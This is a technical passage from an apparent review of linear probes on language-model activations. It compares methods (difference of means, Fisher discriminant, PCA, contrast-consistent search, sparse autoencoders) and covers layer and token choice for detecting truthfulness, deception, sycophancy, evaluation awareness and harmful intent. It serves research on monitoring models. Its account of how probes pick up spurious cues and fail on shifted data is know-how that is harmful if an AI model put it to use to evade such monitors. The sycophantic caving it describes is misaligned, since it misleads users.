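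Some language-model features probably overlap in this way, because a model can represent more features than it has dimensions only if some of them are not orthogonal. But the argument also depends on the second feature being unrelated to the label. If the two are related, the difference of means includes part of the second feature's direction as well as $\theta_t$.

### Filters and patterns

Researchers who study brain recordings met the same problem earlier. *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2014) distinguishes between a filter, which is the set of weights that extracts a signal from the data, and a pattern, which describes how strongly the signal appears in each measurement. In the paper's simplest example, one sensor records a brain signal plus the heartbeat, and a second sensor records only the heartbeat.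 The best filter is $(1, -1)$, because subtracting the second recording leaves the brain signal. The pattern is $(1, 0)$, because the signal reaches only the first sensor. A surgeon who used large filter weights to locate a brain function could therefore cut in the wrong place.

In this terminology, the difference of means is a pattern and the Fisher discriminant is a filter. This gives a statistical form to the distinction between a displacement and a readout. Haufe and colleagues also prove that any linear filter $w$ has a unique corresponding pattern. For a single filter it is proportional to

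$$a \propto \Sigma_x w,$$

where $\Sigma_x$ is the covariance of all the data, with both classes together. Each entry of $a$ is, up to a common factor, the covariance between one coordinate and the classifier's score, so one can compute it from stored activations. In the two-dimensional example,

$$\begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0.8 \\ 0.8 & 1 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ -0.8 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1.36 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix},$$

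which is the direction of the difference of means. (The first variance is 2 rather than 1 because the gap between the class averages adds to it.) A large weight in a probe is therefore no evidence that the coordinate responds to the behaviour. Filter and pattern coincide only in special cases, for instance if all coordinates are uncorrelated and have the same variance, and activations are nothing like that.

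### Directions between the two ends

Adding a constant to the diagonal of $\Sigma$ gives a compromise between the Fisher discriminant and the difference of means. Sadeghi and Becker vary this constant to get a family of directions that runs from one to the other:

$$w_\lambda \propto (\Sigma + \lambda I)^{-1}\,\delta$$

Here $I$ is the identity matrix, and $\lambda$ now sets the strength of the covariance correction rather than a penalty on the weights. The eigenvectors of $\Sigma$ are the axes along which activations vary independently within a class. On an axis with variance $e_k$, the formula multiplies the difference of means by $\lambda/(e_k+\lambda)$, apart from an overall factor. Let $\tau$ be the average within-class variance per dimension. At $\lambda = \tau$, the formula keeps half of the difference on an axis with average variance, 1% on an axis with 99 times the average, and all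 of it on an axis with no variance. A very large $\lambda$ leaves the difference almost unchanged on every axis, so the result is close to the difference of means.

With fewer examples than dimensions, many axes have no measured within-class variance simply because the sample is small. As $\lambda$ approaches zero, the direction approaches the part of $\delta$ that lies along those axes instead of the true Fisher discriminant.

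Sadeghi and Becker tested 13 values of $\lambda$, from a thousandth of $\tau$ to a thousand times $\tau$, as well as the pure difference of means. They used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B-it, which have 8 to 12 billion parameters. The two tasks were to distinguish true from false answers in TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, and positive from negative Yelp reviews. They computed the directions from half of the questions or reviews and measured AUROC on the other half, always using the activation at the last token.

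In all six combinations of model and task, detection was best near $\lambda = \tau$, with an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for the pure difference of means. (For steering, the best directions were closer to the difference of means.) The gap was largest in Gemma, where the difference of means was barely better than chance, at 0.596 on truthfulness and 0.631 on sentiment, while the best directions reached 0.968 and 0.978. If the scores are normally distributed, an AUROC of 0.596 means that the class averages are about a third of a standard deviation apart, and 0.968 means that they are 2.6 standard deviations apart. Both directions came from the same activations and class averages. Most of the length of Gemma's difference of means apparently lies along axes where activations vary widely for reasons unrelated to the label.

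This is strong evidence that correcting for covariance helps on data of the same kind. It doesn't show that the correction helps on other kinds of data, because each direction was trained and tested on the same dataset. The best $\lambda$ also depends on the text. When Sadeghi and Becker used only the first 24 words of each review, followed by a short phrase, the best $\lambda$ for Llama rose from $3\tau$ to $32\tau$. The directions in this family are all computed by formula, so the curve does not directly describe logistic regression probes, which can tend towards the maximum-margin direction instead.

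### Why useful directions can be almost at right angles

At $\lambda = \tau$, close to the best detector, the cosine similarity between the direction and the difference of means was only 0.25 to 0.46 in the same experiments. Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026) found even lower values in *How Language Models Choose Sides*, a study of conflicts between instructions. In one of their 41 types of conflict, the system prompt requires an answer in the JSON data format, but the user asks for plain prose. Probes on Llama-3.1-8B used activations at the last prompt token to predict which instruction the model would follow. The table gives the absolute cosine similarity between the directions, averaged over layers.

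| Pair of methods | Mean absolute cosine |
|---|---|
| Difference of means and Fisher discriminant | 0.022 |
| Difference of means and logistic regression | 0.069 |
| Fisher discriminant and logistic regression | 0.296 |

Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions have an average absolute cosine of about 0.012, so the first pair overlaps barely more than random directions would. All three methods still predicted the outcome far better than chance, though not equally well. The three pairs ranked in the same order in two other models, Qwen2.5-7B and gpt-oss-20b.

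Two probes can have a low cosine similarity and still detect the same thing, because cosine similarity ignores how much each coordinate varies. If we add a third coordinate to the two-dimensional example, with a standard deviation of 0.01 and no relation to the label, the directions $(1, 0, 0)$ and $(1, 0, 10)$ have a cosine similarity of only 0.10. But the third coordinate varies so little that even a weight of 10 adds little variation to the scores, and both directions have an AUROC of 0.92.

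This probably explains part of the result, because inverting the covariance puts large weights on axes with little variance. Balp-Straffon and colleagues added only $10^{-6}$ to the diagonal of the covariance matrix. In Sadeghi and Becker's experiments with the same Llama model, the average within-class variance $\tau$ was about 0.01. If the activations had a similar scale in both studies, the added constant was about a ten-thousandth of $\tau$. This would make the result even closer to the uncorrected inverse than the smallest value that Sadeghi and Becker tried.

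Balp-Straffon and colleagues' three directions are normal to three different planes, which sort many of the same examples alike. The paper describes the directions as normals to the same separating plane, but a plane has only one normal direction. Correlating two probes' scores on a varied set of texts, or comparing their patterns $\Sigma_x w$, is a better way to tell whether they detect the same thing than comparing their weights.

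### What happens when the data change

The Fisher discriminant's advantage depends on the correlations in the training data. The table shows how three fixed directions from the first example would perform on new data with the same class averages but a correlation between the two coordinates other than 0.8. The middle direction is the member of the regularised family at $\lambda = \tau = 1$.

| Correlation in the new data | Difference of means $(1, 0)$ | Regularised $(1, -0.4)$ | Fisher $(1, -0.8)$ |
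|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8, as in training | 0.92 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| 0 | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.87 |
| −0.8 | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.80 |

When the correlation changes sign, the unrelated variation lies along $(1, -1)$ instead of $(1, 1)$. The Fisher direction is almost parallel to $(1, -1)$, so the subtraction that used to remove the interference now adds to it. The Fisher direction and the difference of means perform equally well at a correlation of 0.4. Above that, the Fisher direction is still better, so a moderate change in the data is no reason to abandon the correction. The regularised direction's AUROC is only about 1.5 points lower than the Fisher direction's on familiar data, and it falls less when the correlation changes.

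The AUROC of the difference of means is stable in this table because we assumed that the first coordinate keeps the same variance and the same gap between classes. If new texts varied more in that coordinate, this AUROC would fall too.

The difference of means also picks up any spurious feature that shifts the class averages. Suppose that most of the deceptive training texts are role-play, and that a third coordinate responds to role-play. Its average is 1 for deceptive texts and −1 for honest ones, and it is independent of the other two coordinates within each class. The difference of means becomes $(2, 0, 2)$, so role-play gets as much weight as deception. The Fisher discriminant also includes role-play, and gives it more weight the less the third coordinate varies within each class. The direction is $(5.56, -4.44, 2)$ if that coordinate's standard deviation is 1, and $(5.56, -4.44, 8)$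 if it is 0.5.

| Standard deviation of role-play coordinate | Direction | AUROC, role-play as in training | AUROC, role-play unrelated to deception | AUROC, role-play reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Difference of means | 0.977 | 0.84 | 0.50 |
| 1 | Fisher | 0.997 | 0.98 | 0.90 |
| 0.5 | Difference of means | 0.994 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | Fisher | 0.9999 | 0.93 | 0.25 |

In the reversed data (last column), the honest texts are the role-play ones. Both methods pick up the spurious feature, and which of them does worse as a result depends on the feature. The Fisher discriminant still does well on the reversed data if role-play is a noisy cue, but does worse than chance if role-play is a very reliable one. Test data of the same kind as the training data would not show this problem, because the spurious feature raises AUROC there. Logistic regression has the same weakness, since it converges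 to the Fisher discriminant on data like these.

Marks and Tegmark give a real example of a feature whose relation to the label reverses. For statements such as "The city of Paris is in France", the correlation between truth and the log-probability that LLaMA-2-70B assigned to the text was 0.85. For negated versions, such as "The city of Paris is not in France", it was −0.63, because "France" remains a likely ending even though it makes the sentence false. A probe trained only on the statements without negation could therefore rely on how probable the text is, or on how closely the city and the country are associated.

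They addressed this by training on statements and their negations together. A feature that goes up with truth in one half of the data and down in the other shifts the class averages much less, and in the role-play example an even mixture would reduce its weight to zero in both methods. Training on both improved average accuracy on other datasets. Part of the gain came from the fact that the training data now included the word "not". But training on "larger than" and "smaller than" statements together also improved accuracy on test sets with a very different structure, which suggests that the mixture had removed some unwanted features from the direction.

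## What do directions from principal components, contrast consistency and sparse autoencoders offer?

Logistic regression and the difference of means need a label for every training text. Other methods use the structure of the activations to find a direction: the axis along which the activations vary most, a direction whose scores satisfy a rule of logic, or a feature that a second network has learned from unlabelled text. These methods are most attractive when labels are scarce or unreliable, for example when nobody can tell which of a model's answers are true. Most of them still use labels at some stage, and each can find a direction that tracks something other than the behaviour of interest.

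### Principal components of pair differences

The first principal component of a set of vectors is the direction along which they vary most. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023) use it in linear artificial tomography (LAT), a method they introduce in *Representation Engineering*. To find a direction for truthfulness, they put each question and answer into a template that ends "The amount of truthfulness in the answer is", and store the activation at the last token. They group the texts into pairs (usually 5 to 128 pairs), subtract one activation from the other within each pair and scale each difference to length 1. The first principal component of these differences is the "reading vector", which is used like any other direction to score new texts.

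For a behaviour such as honesty, Zou and colleagues use instructed pairs, with one honest and one dishonest prompt, and multiply every second difference by −1. This matters because principal component analysis (PCA) starts by subtracting the average. If every difference were honest minus dishonest, that average would be the difference of means, and PCA would throw it away. Let the differences have mean $\delta$ and covariance $C$ before the sign flips. Leaving out the rescaling to length 1, the reading vector is then the leading eigenvector of

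$$\delta\delta^{\top} + C.$$

If the differences are similar from pair to pair, $C$ is small and the reading vector nearly matches the difference of means. If they vary a lot along some other axis, PCA can return that axis instead.

PCA on the differences between random pairs of texts needs no labels, but it is more likely to find a direction unrelated to the behaviour. Suppose that positive and negative texts are equally common and that their means are 2 apart on the first coordinate, with a within-class variance of 1. A second, independent coordinate depends only on the topic. Two random texts have different labels half of the time, so the label contributes $2^2/2 = 2$ to the variance of the differences on the first coordinate, and variation within the classes contributes another 2, for a total of 4. If the topic coordinate has standard deviation $s$, its differences have variance $2s^2$.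 At $s = 1.4$ this is 3.9, so the first principal component follows the behaviour and has an AUROC of 0.92. At $s = 1.5$ it is 4.5, so the component follows the topic and has an AUROC of 0.5. The difference of means is $(2, 0)$ in both cases.

The template is meant to make the behaviour the largest source of variation, and Zou and colleagues report much lower accuracy on one task without it. They warn that even with a template, a small fraction of runs can do much worse than average when the sampled texts differ in some superficial way. On TruthfulQA, the accuracy of LLaMA-2-Chat-13B's reading vectors averaged 49.6% over 15 random draws of training texts, with a standard deviation of 4.6 points. In another case of a wrong target, their reading vector for immorality also responded to the words "use the gun" in harmless text.

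PCA cannot distinguish a direction from its opposite, so someone has to decide which end means "truthful". Zou and colleagues use labels to decide this and to choose the layer. In the TruthfulQA experiment, they used 25 labelled examples for both.

### Contrast-consistent search

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, look for truth through a rule that it has to obey: a statement and its negation cannot both be true. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), answers every yes–no question twice, once with "Yes" and once with "No", and stores the activations $x_i^+$ and $x_i^-$. It subtracts the average "Yes" activation from all the "Yes" activations and the average "No" activation from all the "No" ones. A linear probe with a logistic function then turns each activation into a probability that the answer is true, $p_i^+$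 or $p_i^-$. Training minimises

$$L = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[\left(p_i^+ - (1 - p_i^-)\right)^2 + \min(p_i^+, p_i^-)^2\right].$$

The first term is zero if the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe that always output 0.5 would meet this condition, so the second term penalises uncertain outputs. Probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5 give a loss of 0.25, while 0.9 and 0.2 give 0.05. The second term is not enough on its own, because a probe that gave every answer a probability of 0 would reduce it to zero.

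Subtracting the averages removes the difference in wording. Suppose that the activations are

$$x_i^{\pm} = c_i \pm u \pm z_i t,$$

where $c_i$ depends on the question, $u$ on the word "Yes" or "No", and $t$ on truth, with $z_i = 1$ if the correct answer is yes and $z_i = -1$ if it is no. If both answers are equally often correct, the averages are $\bar{c} \pm u$, and the subtraction leaves $(c_i - \bar{c}) \pm z_i t$. If the correct answer were always yes, the subtraction would remove $t$ as well. Burns and colleagues balanced the correct answers in their datasets, which is already a use of labels. They also used labels to decide which end of the direction meant "yes", by taking the higher of the two possible accuracies on the test set, though they describe a way to do this without labels in principle.

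A more basic problem is that a probe can reach zero loss by tracking any yes–no property of the question instead of truth. For example, a probe that gives $p^+ = 1$ and $p^- = 0$ for questions that mention an animal, and the reverse for all others, is perfectly consistent and confident, so its loss is zero. A linear probe can do this if the activations contain a term $\pm g_i s$, where $g_i$ is 1 for animal questions and −1 for the rest. This is the central objection in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023). *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) similarly argues that the subtraction removes the most prominent difference within a pair, which is the wording, but that the next most prominent difference need not be knowledge.

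On ordinary question sets, CCS found a direction related to truth. Its accuracy averaged 71.2% over five models and ten datasets, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers, adjusted so that both possible answers were equally frequent, and 83.7% for logistic regression trained with labels. CCS therefore achieved about a quarter of the improvement that labels gave. A direction trained only on Amazon reviews averaged 71.8% on the other datasets, so what CCS found was not specific to one dataset.

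Burns and colleagues also tried to mislead the models by putting wrongly answered questions before the real one. The accuracy of UnifiedQA, a question-answering model, fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS went from 82.1% to 83.8%. This is the paper's best evidence that CCS can recover knowledge that the output does not show. However, the result held only when CCS used activations from the part of the network that reads the question. With activations from the part that writes the answer, its accuracy fell from 81.0% to 73.5%. Correctly answered questions had a similar effect on the models, so the added text may have been unfamiliar rather than misleading.

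*Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models* (Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal, 2026) uses the same loss on 16 models to separate harmful statements from safe ones, such as "Women are too emotional to lead" from "Women are effective leaders in many fields". It also tests whether the probe classifies a statement and its negation consistently. Replacing "not" with a meaningless marker made the scores worse in models that had separated the statements well, so those scores probably depended on the meaning of the negation. But most of the harmful statements are also false, so it is hard to know whether the probe detects harm or falsehood.

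### Clustering

Clustering divides the activations into groups without labels, and the groups then serve as classes. K-means with two groups starts from two centres, assigns each activation to the nearer centre, moves each centre to the average of its group, and repeats these last two steps until the groups stop changing. The direction is the difference between the two centres, so this is a difference of means with guessed labels. If the texts fall more naturally into two topics than into honest and dishonest, the groups will separate the topics instead.

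Burns and colleagues used clustering to test how much their result depended on the loss. They subtracted the averages as before and took the difference within each pair, which is $2z_i t$ in the simplified model above. Questions whose answer is yes should therefore lie on one side of zero and the rest on the other. Splitting them along the first principal component gave 70.1% accuracy, and searching for a direction that separates them clearly into two groups gave 70.2%. The two-term loss added only about one point, so most of the accuracy apparently came from building the pairs and subtracting the averages.

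Zou and colleagues report a much larger gap in the other direction: 82% for LAT and 69% for CCS over six tasks on DeBERTa. But they also used different templates and read a different token, so the gap can't be attributed to PCA. When they compared several ways of computing a direction on one task, judging which of two scenarios is more pleasant, logistic regression was the most accurate.

### Features from a sparse autoencoder

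A sparse autoencoder learns to rewrite activations as combinations of a few features from a large dictionary. It computes the strength of feature $j$ from the activation $x$ and then tries to rebuild $x$ from the active features:

$$f_j = a(e_j \cdot x + b_j), \qquad \hat{x} = c + \sum_j f_j\,d_j.$$

The function $a$ sets low values to zero, so a single feature is a linear classifier with direction $e_j$ and a cutoff. Training makes $\hat{x}$ close to $x$ while keeping most of the $f_j$ at zero. Training an autoencoder takes a lot of computation. The GPT-4o autoencoder used in *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring* (Tillman and Mossing, 2025) had about 512,000 features, 64 of them active at each token, and was trained on activations from more than 140 billion tokens.

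Somebody then has to find the right feature. They can have a language model write a short description of each feature from texts on which it is active, then pick the feature whose description fits. They can also pick the feature that best separates labelled examples, or select perhaps 16 or 128 features in this way and fit a logistic regression to them. The regression needs as many labels as an ordinary probe.

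### AxBench

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared these methods on 500 concepts, using two layers each of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. The concepts came from descriptions of sparse-autoencoder features, so each had a feature that was supposed to detect it. Each concept had 144 labelled training texts and about 72 test texts. The test set included hard negatives, such as texts that use a related word in another sense.

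| Method | Use of labels | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | Computing the direction | 0.942 |
| Linear probe | Fitting the direction | 0.940 |
| Autoencoder feature with the best training AUROC | Choosing the feature | 0.917 |
| Logistic regression on word counts | Fitting the weights | 0.914 |
| LAT with random pairs | None | 0.712 |
| Autoencoder feature with the matching description | None | 0.695 |
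| First principal component of positive texts | Selecting the positive texts | 0.652 |

The autoencoder did far better when the feature was chosen using labels rather than descriptions. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that poor descriptions at least partly explain the low score of 0.695. But anyone with the 144 labels can use them to compute the difference of means, which scored higher and needs no autoencoder.

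AxBench is a weaker test of LAT and PCA. For LAT, it paired tokens at random and did not use the templates that Zou and colleagues found important. For PCA, it computed the direction from positive texts alone. These all contain the concept, so they probably vary most in other ways. The highest scores also need some caution. A classifier using word counts alone scored 0.914, and GPT-4o-mini wrote the positive texts while Gemma wrote the ordinary negatives, so a classifier could use differences in style to tell them apart. The concepts are mostly things a text mentions, so the ranking may not hold for behaviours like deception.

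### Harder tests of sparse-autoencoder probes

With plenty of clean data, an ordinary probe should be hard to beat. Researchers hoped that a classifier limited to a few meaningful sparse autoencoder features would learn fewer accidental patterns when data are scarce, noisy or different from the test data. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested this on 113 datasets, mainly with Gemma-2-9B. For each dataset, they selected the method that did best on validation data, then tested whether adding autoencoder probes to the options improved results on the test data. With enough balanced data, they selected an autoencoder probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and adding these probes slightly lowered average AUROC. Adding them also gave no meaningful gain with as few as two training examples or with very unequal classes. Where validation data would have been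 misleading, they compared an autoencoder probe directly with logistic regression. The autoencoder probe did no better with randomly flipped labels and often did worse on eight datasets with changed test texts.

In one of those eight, the task was to detect the phrase "living room", and a single feature had an AUROC of 0.99 on English text. Its AUROC fell to 0.64 on French translations because the feature did not respond to the French phrase. The feature's description, "mentions of living rooms", did not indicate this.

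In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested the same hope on detecting harmful intent in requests to Gemma 2 9B. They trained on about 4,000 prompts and tested on new datasets with new jailbreaks, which are texts designed to get around a model's refusals. Ordinary linear probes were nearly perfect even on the new data. No single autoencoder feature could fit the training set, but about 20 together could. Those 20 also did well on held-out prompts of the same kind, though they were clearly worse on the new data. Training the autoencoder further on chat data closed about half of the gap.

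The model may have no single concept of harmful intent, in which case the ordinary probe succeeds by combining many concepts. The autoencoder may also have missed relevant information. A linear probe trained on the rebuilt activations $\hat{x}$ did significantly worse on new data than one trained on the originals, which supports this second explanation. Later results in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* also make such losses seem likely. On artificial data whose true features were known, three of the four types of autoencoder recovered only 7–9% of those features while accounting for about 71% of the variance.

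Tillman and Mossing got better results for autoencoders on GPT-4o, where probes on autoencoder features generally beat ordinary linear probes on harassment, violence and factual errors. However, the autoencoder probes used each feature's maximum over all tokens, while the ordinary probes read only the last token. In tests by Kantamneni and colleagues, autoencoder probes beat the alternatives on 2.2% of datasets when both read the last token, and on 19.6% when only the autoencoder probes could use all tokens. The figure fell to 8.7% when they added an ordinary probe that learns which tokens to weight. Tillman and Mossing did not test a probe of that type, so some of their autoencoders' advantage probably came from reading more tokens. Their autoencoder probes also generalised worse than ordinary ones in two of four tests on a new language or format.

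### Few labels, readable features and confounds

LAT needs few labels, but a capable model can often classify text with none if asked directly. On GPT-4o, Tillman and Mossing found LAT competitive with supervised probes in some cases with little data, but never better than asking the model whether the text contained, say, violence. LAT already asks the model that question, so reading the answer takes no extra work. On the weaker LLaMA-2 models, however, Zou and colleagues had found that LAT's reading vectors usually beat the model's own ratings. Using labels to form pairs of opposite classes hardly improved LAT on GPT-4o, so a lack of labels was probably not its main weakness.

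The stronger argument for CCS is that some questions have no reliable labels. But without labels, one can't directly check whether the direction it finds represents truth or some other consistent property. One can test the direction on questions with known answers and hope that it carries over, but one can do the same with a supervised probe.

Readable features are an advantage when their descriptions are right. Kantamneni and colleagues found a feature that identified places in Italy with an AUROC of 0.989, but its description was "names of researchers and scientific authors", so anyone choosing features by description would have missed it.

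The best-supported use of sparse autoencoders here is finding faults in a dataset. In a collection of human and ChatGPT texts, Kantamneni and colleagues found that a punctuation feature distinguished the two with an AUROC of 0.82, because the ChatGPT texts more often ended in a full stop and the human texts in a space. Smith and colleagues similarly found formatting differences between their harmful and harmless prompts, and removed them before comparing methods. This may have helped the ordinary probes, which could otherwise have learned the formatting. An ordinary probe can also reveal such faults. When Kantamneni and colleagues ran theirs on 2.8 million tokens of other text, punctuation scored highest. An autoencoder makes the faults easier to find because it separates the cues and often comes with descriptions of them, whereas a probe combines them into one score.

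Wrong labels can also affect a single feature less than they affect logistic regression. In CoLA, a standard set of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, the combined vote of three language models differed from 25% of the labels. On those sentences, a single feature for ungrammatical text matched the vote considerably more often than logistic regression did, probably because the labels were used only to select the feature, while logistic regression fitted all its weights to them. Over all sentences, the two were about equally accurate.

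Marks, a co-author of *The Geometry of Truth*, disputes that these experiments test sparse autoencoders fairly. He thinks even a perfect list of a model's concepts might not make a probe with few inputs generalise better. He thinks a fairer test would let people read the features and remove those that should not matter. In earlier work he had used this method to remove gender from a classifier of people's occupations, without labelled data that isolated gender. Deleting gendered words later turned out to work well on the same task, and he accepts that the task was easier than he had thought. Kantamneni and colleagues tried a version of the method in which a language model judged how relevant each feature was. Dropping the less relevant features raised AUROC on new data by 0.024 for the "living room" task and by 0.052 for another, much less than the autoencoder probes had lost when the data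 changed.

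## Which layer, component and tokens should be read?

A probe can read the whole residual stream or the output of one component, at any layer and any token. On data like the training data, the exact layer usually matters little past roughly the first third of the network. The choice of tokens can matter much more.

### Choosing a layer

Researchers usually train probes at a range of layers and keep the layer with the best cross-validated accuracy on the training data. McKenzie and colleagues did this for high-stakes requests on Llama-3.3-70B. Accuracy rose until layer 30 of 80 and then fell slowly, but they used layer 31 because it had done best in an earlier run. For two smaller models they tried only every fifth layer, which is enough if neighbouring layers give similar results.

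Choosing the layer on the test data inflates the reported accuracy, because the highest test score is partly luck. Suppose probes at all 32 layers of a model have a true AUROC of 0.75. On a test set of 54 texts, the size of AI Liar, each measured AUROC is typically off by about 0.07. If these errors were independent, the highest of the 32 measurements would average about 0.89. With 1,000 texts, the typical error is 0.015 and the highest would average 0.78. Real errors are correlated, because neighbouring layers have similar activations and every layer is tested on the same texts, so the real inflation is smaller. Choosing the layer on an out-of-distribution test also defeats the test's purpose, which is to measure how well the probe does on data that played no part in building it.

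In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) used probes to distinguish safety and capability test prompts from ordinary users' prompts. The best layer in each of the six models had an AUROC above 0.7, but they chose that layer using the same prompts on which they measured the AUROC. Someone who had to choose a layer beforehand could do much worse, since several layers of the Olmo models had an AUROC below 0.5.

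### How flat the peak is

Sadeghi and Becker chose their layer in advance, at about 0.44 of the model's depth, and then checked the choice by testing ten depths. They tested probes for truthfulness, for sentiment, and for predicting, before the model answered a trivia question, whether at least one of its six attempts would be correct. The table gives AUROCs for Gemma-3-12B at seven of the ten depths.

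| Depth | Truthfulness | Sentiment | Trivia |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.125 | 0.821 | 0.831 | 0.650 |
| 0.25 | 0.894 | 0.922 | 0.885 |
| 0.375 | 0.947 | 0.975 | 0.929 |
| 0.44 | 0.968 | 0.978 | 0.933 |
| 0.5 | 0.971 | 0.977 | 0.937 |
| 0.625 | 0.959 | 0.972 | 0.928 |
| 0.875 | 0.949 | 0.967 | 0.915 |

At depths of 0.375 and above, AUROC varied by at most 0.04 across layers for each combination of model and task. Averaged over the three tasks, the layer at depth 0.44 scored within 0.004 of the best layer in Gemma and Qwen, and it was the best of the ten layers compared in Llama. Sadeghi and Becker also chose the best layer on one half of the held-out data and measured it on the other half, and the results barely changed. The held-out data included about 2,900 answers for truthfulness and 1,000 reviews for sentiment, so chance had little effect on the scores.

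The plateau makes sense because information that one layer writes to the residual stream stays available to a probe at later layers unless something overwrites it.

The direction can change in meaning between layers even where the curve on familiar data is flat. Marks and Tegmark compared plain statements about cities with their negated versions in LLaMA-2-13B. In early layers, the direction separating true from false statements in one set is opposite to that in the other. The two directions are at right angles in somewhat later layers and line up only later still. A probe trained on the plain statements at an early layer could therefore score well in cross-validation but classify the negated statements backwards. Cross-validation would reveal this only if the training data included both kinds of statement.

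### Why complex behaviours can peak later

A layer can only combine information that earlier layers have computed. To represent that a reply is sycophantic, for example, a model has to work out what the user claims, whether the claim is true and whether the reply endorses it. The third step is useful only after the first two. Marks and Tegmark found a similar pattern, in which true and false statements separated later in the network when each statement joined two claims with "and".

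Bajwa and Poesio offer the same explanation for their detection layers in Llama-3.1-8B, which were 12 for deception, 19 for sycophancy and 20 for high-stakes requests. The deception probe reads a median of six tokens and has to detect a single contrast between two system prompts, while the high-stakes probe reads a median of 58 tokens that describe a whole situation. The evidence for this explanation is thin, because the deception probe's cross-validated AUROC was at least 0.996 at every layer from 11 to 20, and they chose the earliest of the best layers. Layer 20 would have worked nearly as well for deception, so the gap between layers 12 and 20 reflects where the signal first becomes clear more than where it has to be read.

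The best depth also varies between models. On the same high-stakes training data, the best layer was 63% of the way through the 8-billion-parameter model and 39% of the way through Llama-3.3-70B. The larger model may form the concept relatively earlier, but the two studies also used different probes and measures to compare layers.

The best layer can also change with the wording of the prompt, so a layer chosen with one prompt format may be a poor choice for another. Maheswaran and Desarkar (2026), in *A Unified View on Emotion Representation in Large Language Models*, trained probes to sort texts into six emotions from the activation at the last token. On Twitter messages given to Llama-3.1-8B without any instruction, accuracy peaked at 57% around layers 3 to 7 and then gradually fell. When the prompt asked the model to identify the emotion, accuracy kept rising, to 81% around layer 26.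 One explanation is that the model moves information about the emotion to the last token mainly when it helps predict the next word. But accuracy never exceeded 58% with a longer instruction that had the same intent, so asking for the emotion is not enough by itself.

### Residual stream, attention heads and feed-forward blocks

Because the residual stream is a running sum, a probe's score splits exactly into one term per component. If $a_{i,k}^{(j)}$ is the contribution of head $j$ in layer $k$ at token $i$, and $f_{i,k}$ that of the feed-forward block, the score at layer $\ell$ is

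$$w \cdot h_{i,\ell} = w \cdot h_{i,0} + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell}\Big(\sum_j w \cdot a_{i,k}^{(j)} + w \cdot f_{i,k}\Big)$$

A residual-stream probe can use evidence spread over many components, but it also picks up unrelated variation from all of them. A probe on a single head avoids most of this variation and has fewer weights to fit. In Llama-3.1-8B, a head computes only 128 numbers, which a matrix then expands to the residual stream's 4,096. A feed-forward output also has 4,096 numbers but contains only what one layer adds.

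*Inference-Time Intervention* (2023) is the best-known use of single heads, and its method aims to make a model's answers more truthful. It fits one logistic regression probe to each attention head, using questions with correct and incorrect answers, and ranks the heads by the probes' accuracy on validation data. It then shifts the activations of the top-ranked heads during generation. The probes serve mainly to choose where to intervene, which a monitor that only detects a behaviour doesn't need to do.

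Searching over heads also makes lucky results more likely. If none of Llama-3.1-8B's 1,024 heads contained any information about the label and their errors were independent, the best head would still reach an AUROC of about 0.75 on 54 validation texts. Comparing the results with those from shuffled labels helps to detect such flukes. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) does this for probes that predict a multiple-choice answer from each head's output at the final token. Its baseline is the average accuracy over many shuffles, which corrects for some answers being more common than others. To correct for picking the best head as well, one would have to compare it with the best head in each shuffle.

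*Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues, 2026) compared all three components on whether a model that has answered a question correctly gives in or stands by its answer when the user expresses doubt. In Gemma-3-4B, residual-stream probes reached 99.6% accuracy at layer 15, and feed-forward probes reached 97.3% at around layer 10. Attention-head probes had high accuracy only for a few heads in the middle layers.

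Genadi and colleagues emphasise the heads because steering worked best there, but accuracy on the residual stream was already 99.6%, so no head could be noticeably better for detection. The task may also have been easy. Accuracy was already high in early layers, and in the paper's example the sycophantic reply opens with an apology, so some of the signal could come from wording. The residual stream is therefore the sensible default for detection. Reading single heads is mainly useful for finding out where in the model the information comes from.

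### Finding the right token by patching

Instead of trying probes at every token, one can test which activations the model itself relies on. In activation patching, researchers run a model on two texts, copy one activation from the first run into the second, and see how much the output changes. Marks and Tegmark gave LLaMA-2-13B a prompt with two labelled examples, followed by "The city of Chicago is in Canada. This statement is:". They ran it again with "Toronto" in place of "Chicago", which makes the statement true, and stored the activations. Then they repeated the false version many times, each time replacing the activation at one token and one layer with its counterpart from the true version. For each replacement they recorded

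$$\log P(\text{TRUE}) - \log P(\text{FALSE}).$$

Three groups of activations had a large effect. One was at the city's name and probably represents the city. Another was at the end of the prompt, in late layers, where the model already represents the word it is about to output. The third was at the last word of the statement and the full stop after it. Since these activations come after the whole statement but well before the answer, Marks and Tegmark inferred that they store whether the statement is true, and trained their probes there. For LLaMA-2-13B, they read layer 15 at the full stop.

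They preferred the full stop to the last word because the word's own identity can dominate the activation. When they read the last word instead, the main axes of variation sometimes grouped statements by their ending, so that all the statements ending in "China" were together whether true or false. A full stop starts from the same vector in every statement, so any difference in its activation must come from the context. The last token of a formatted chat prompt has the same advantage, because it is usually the same marker in every text.

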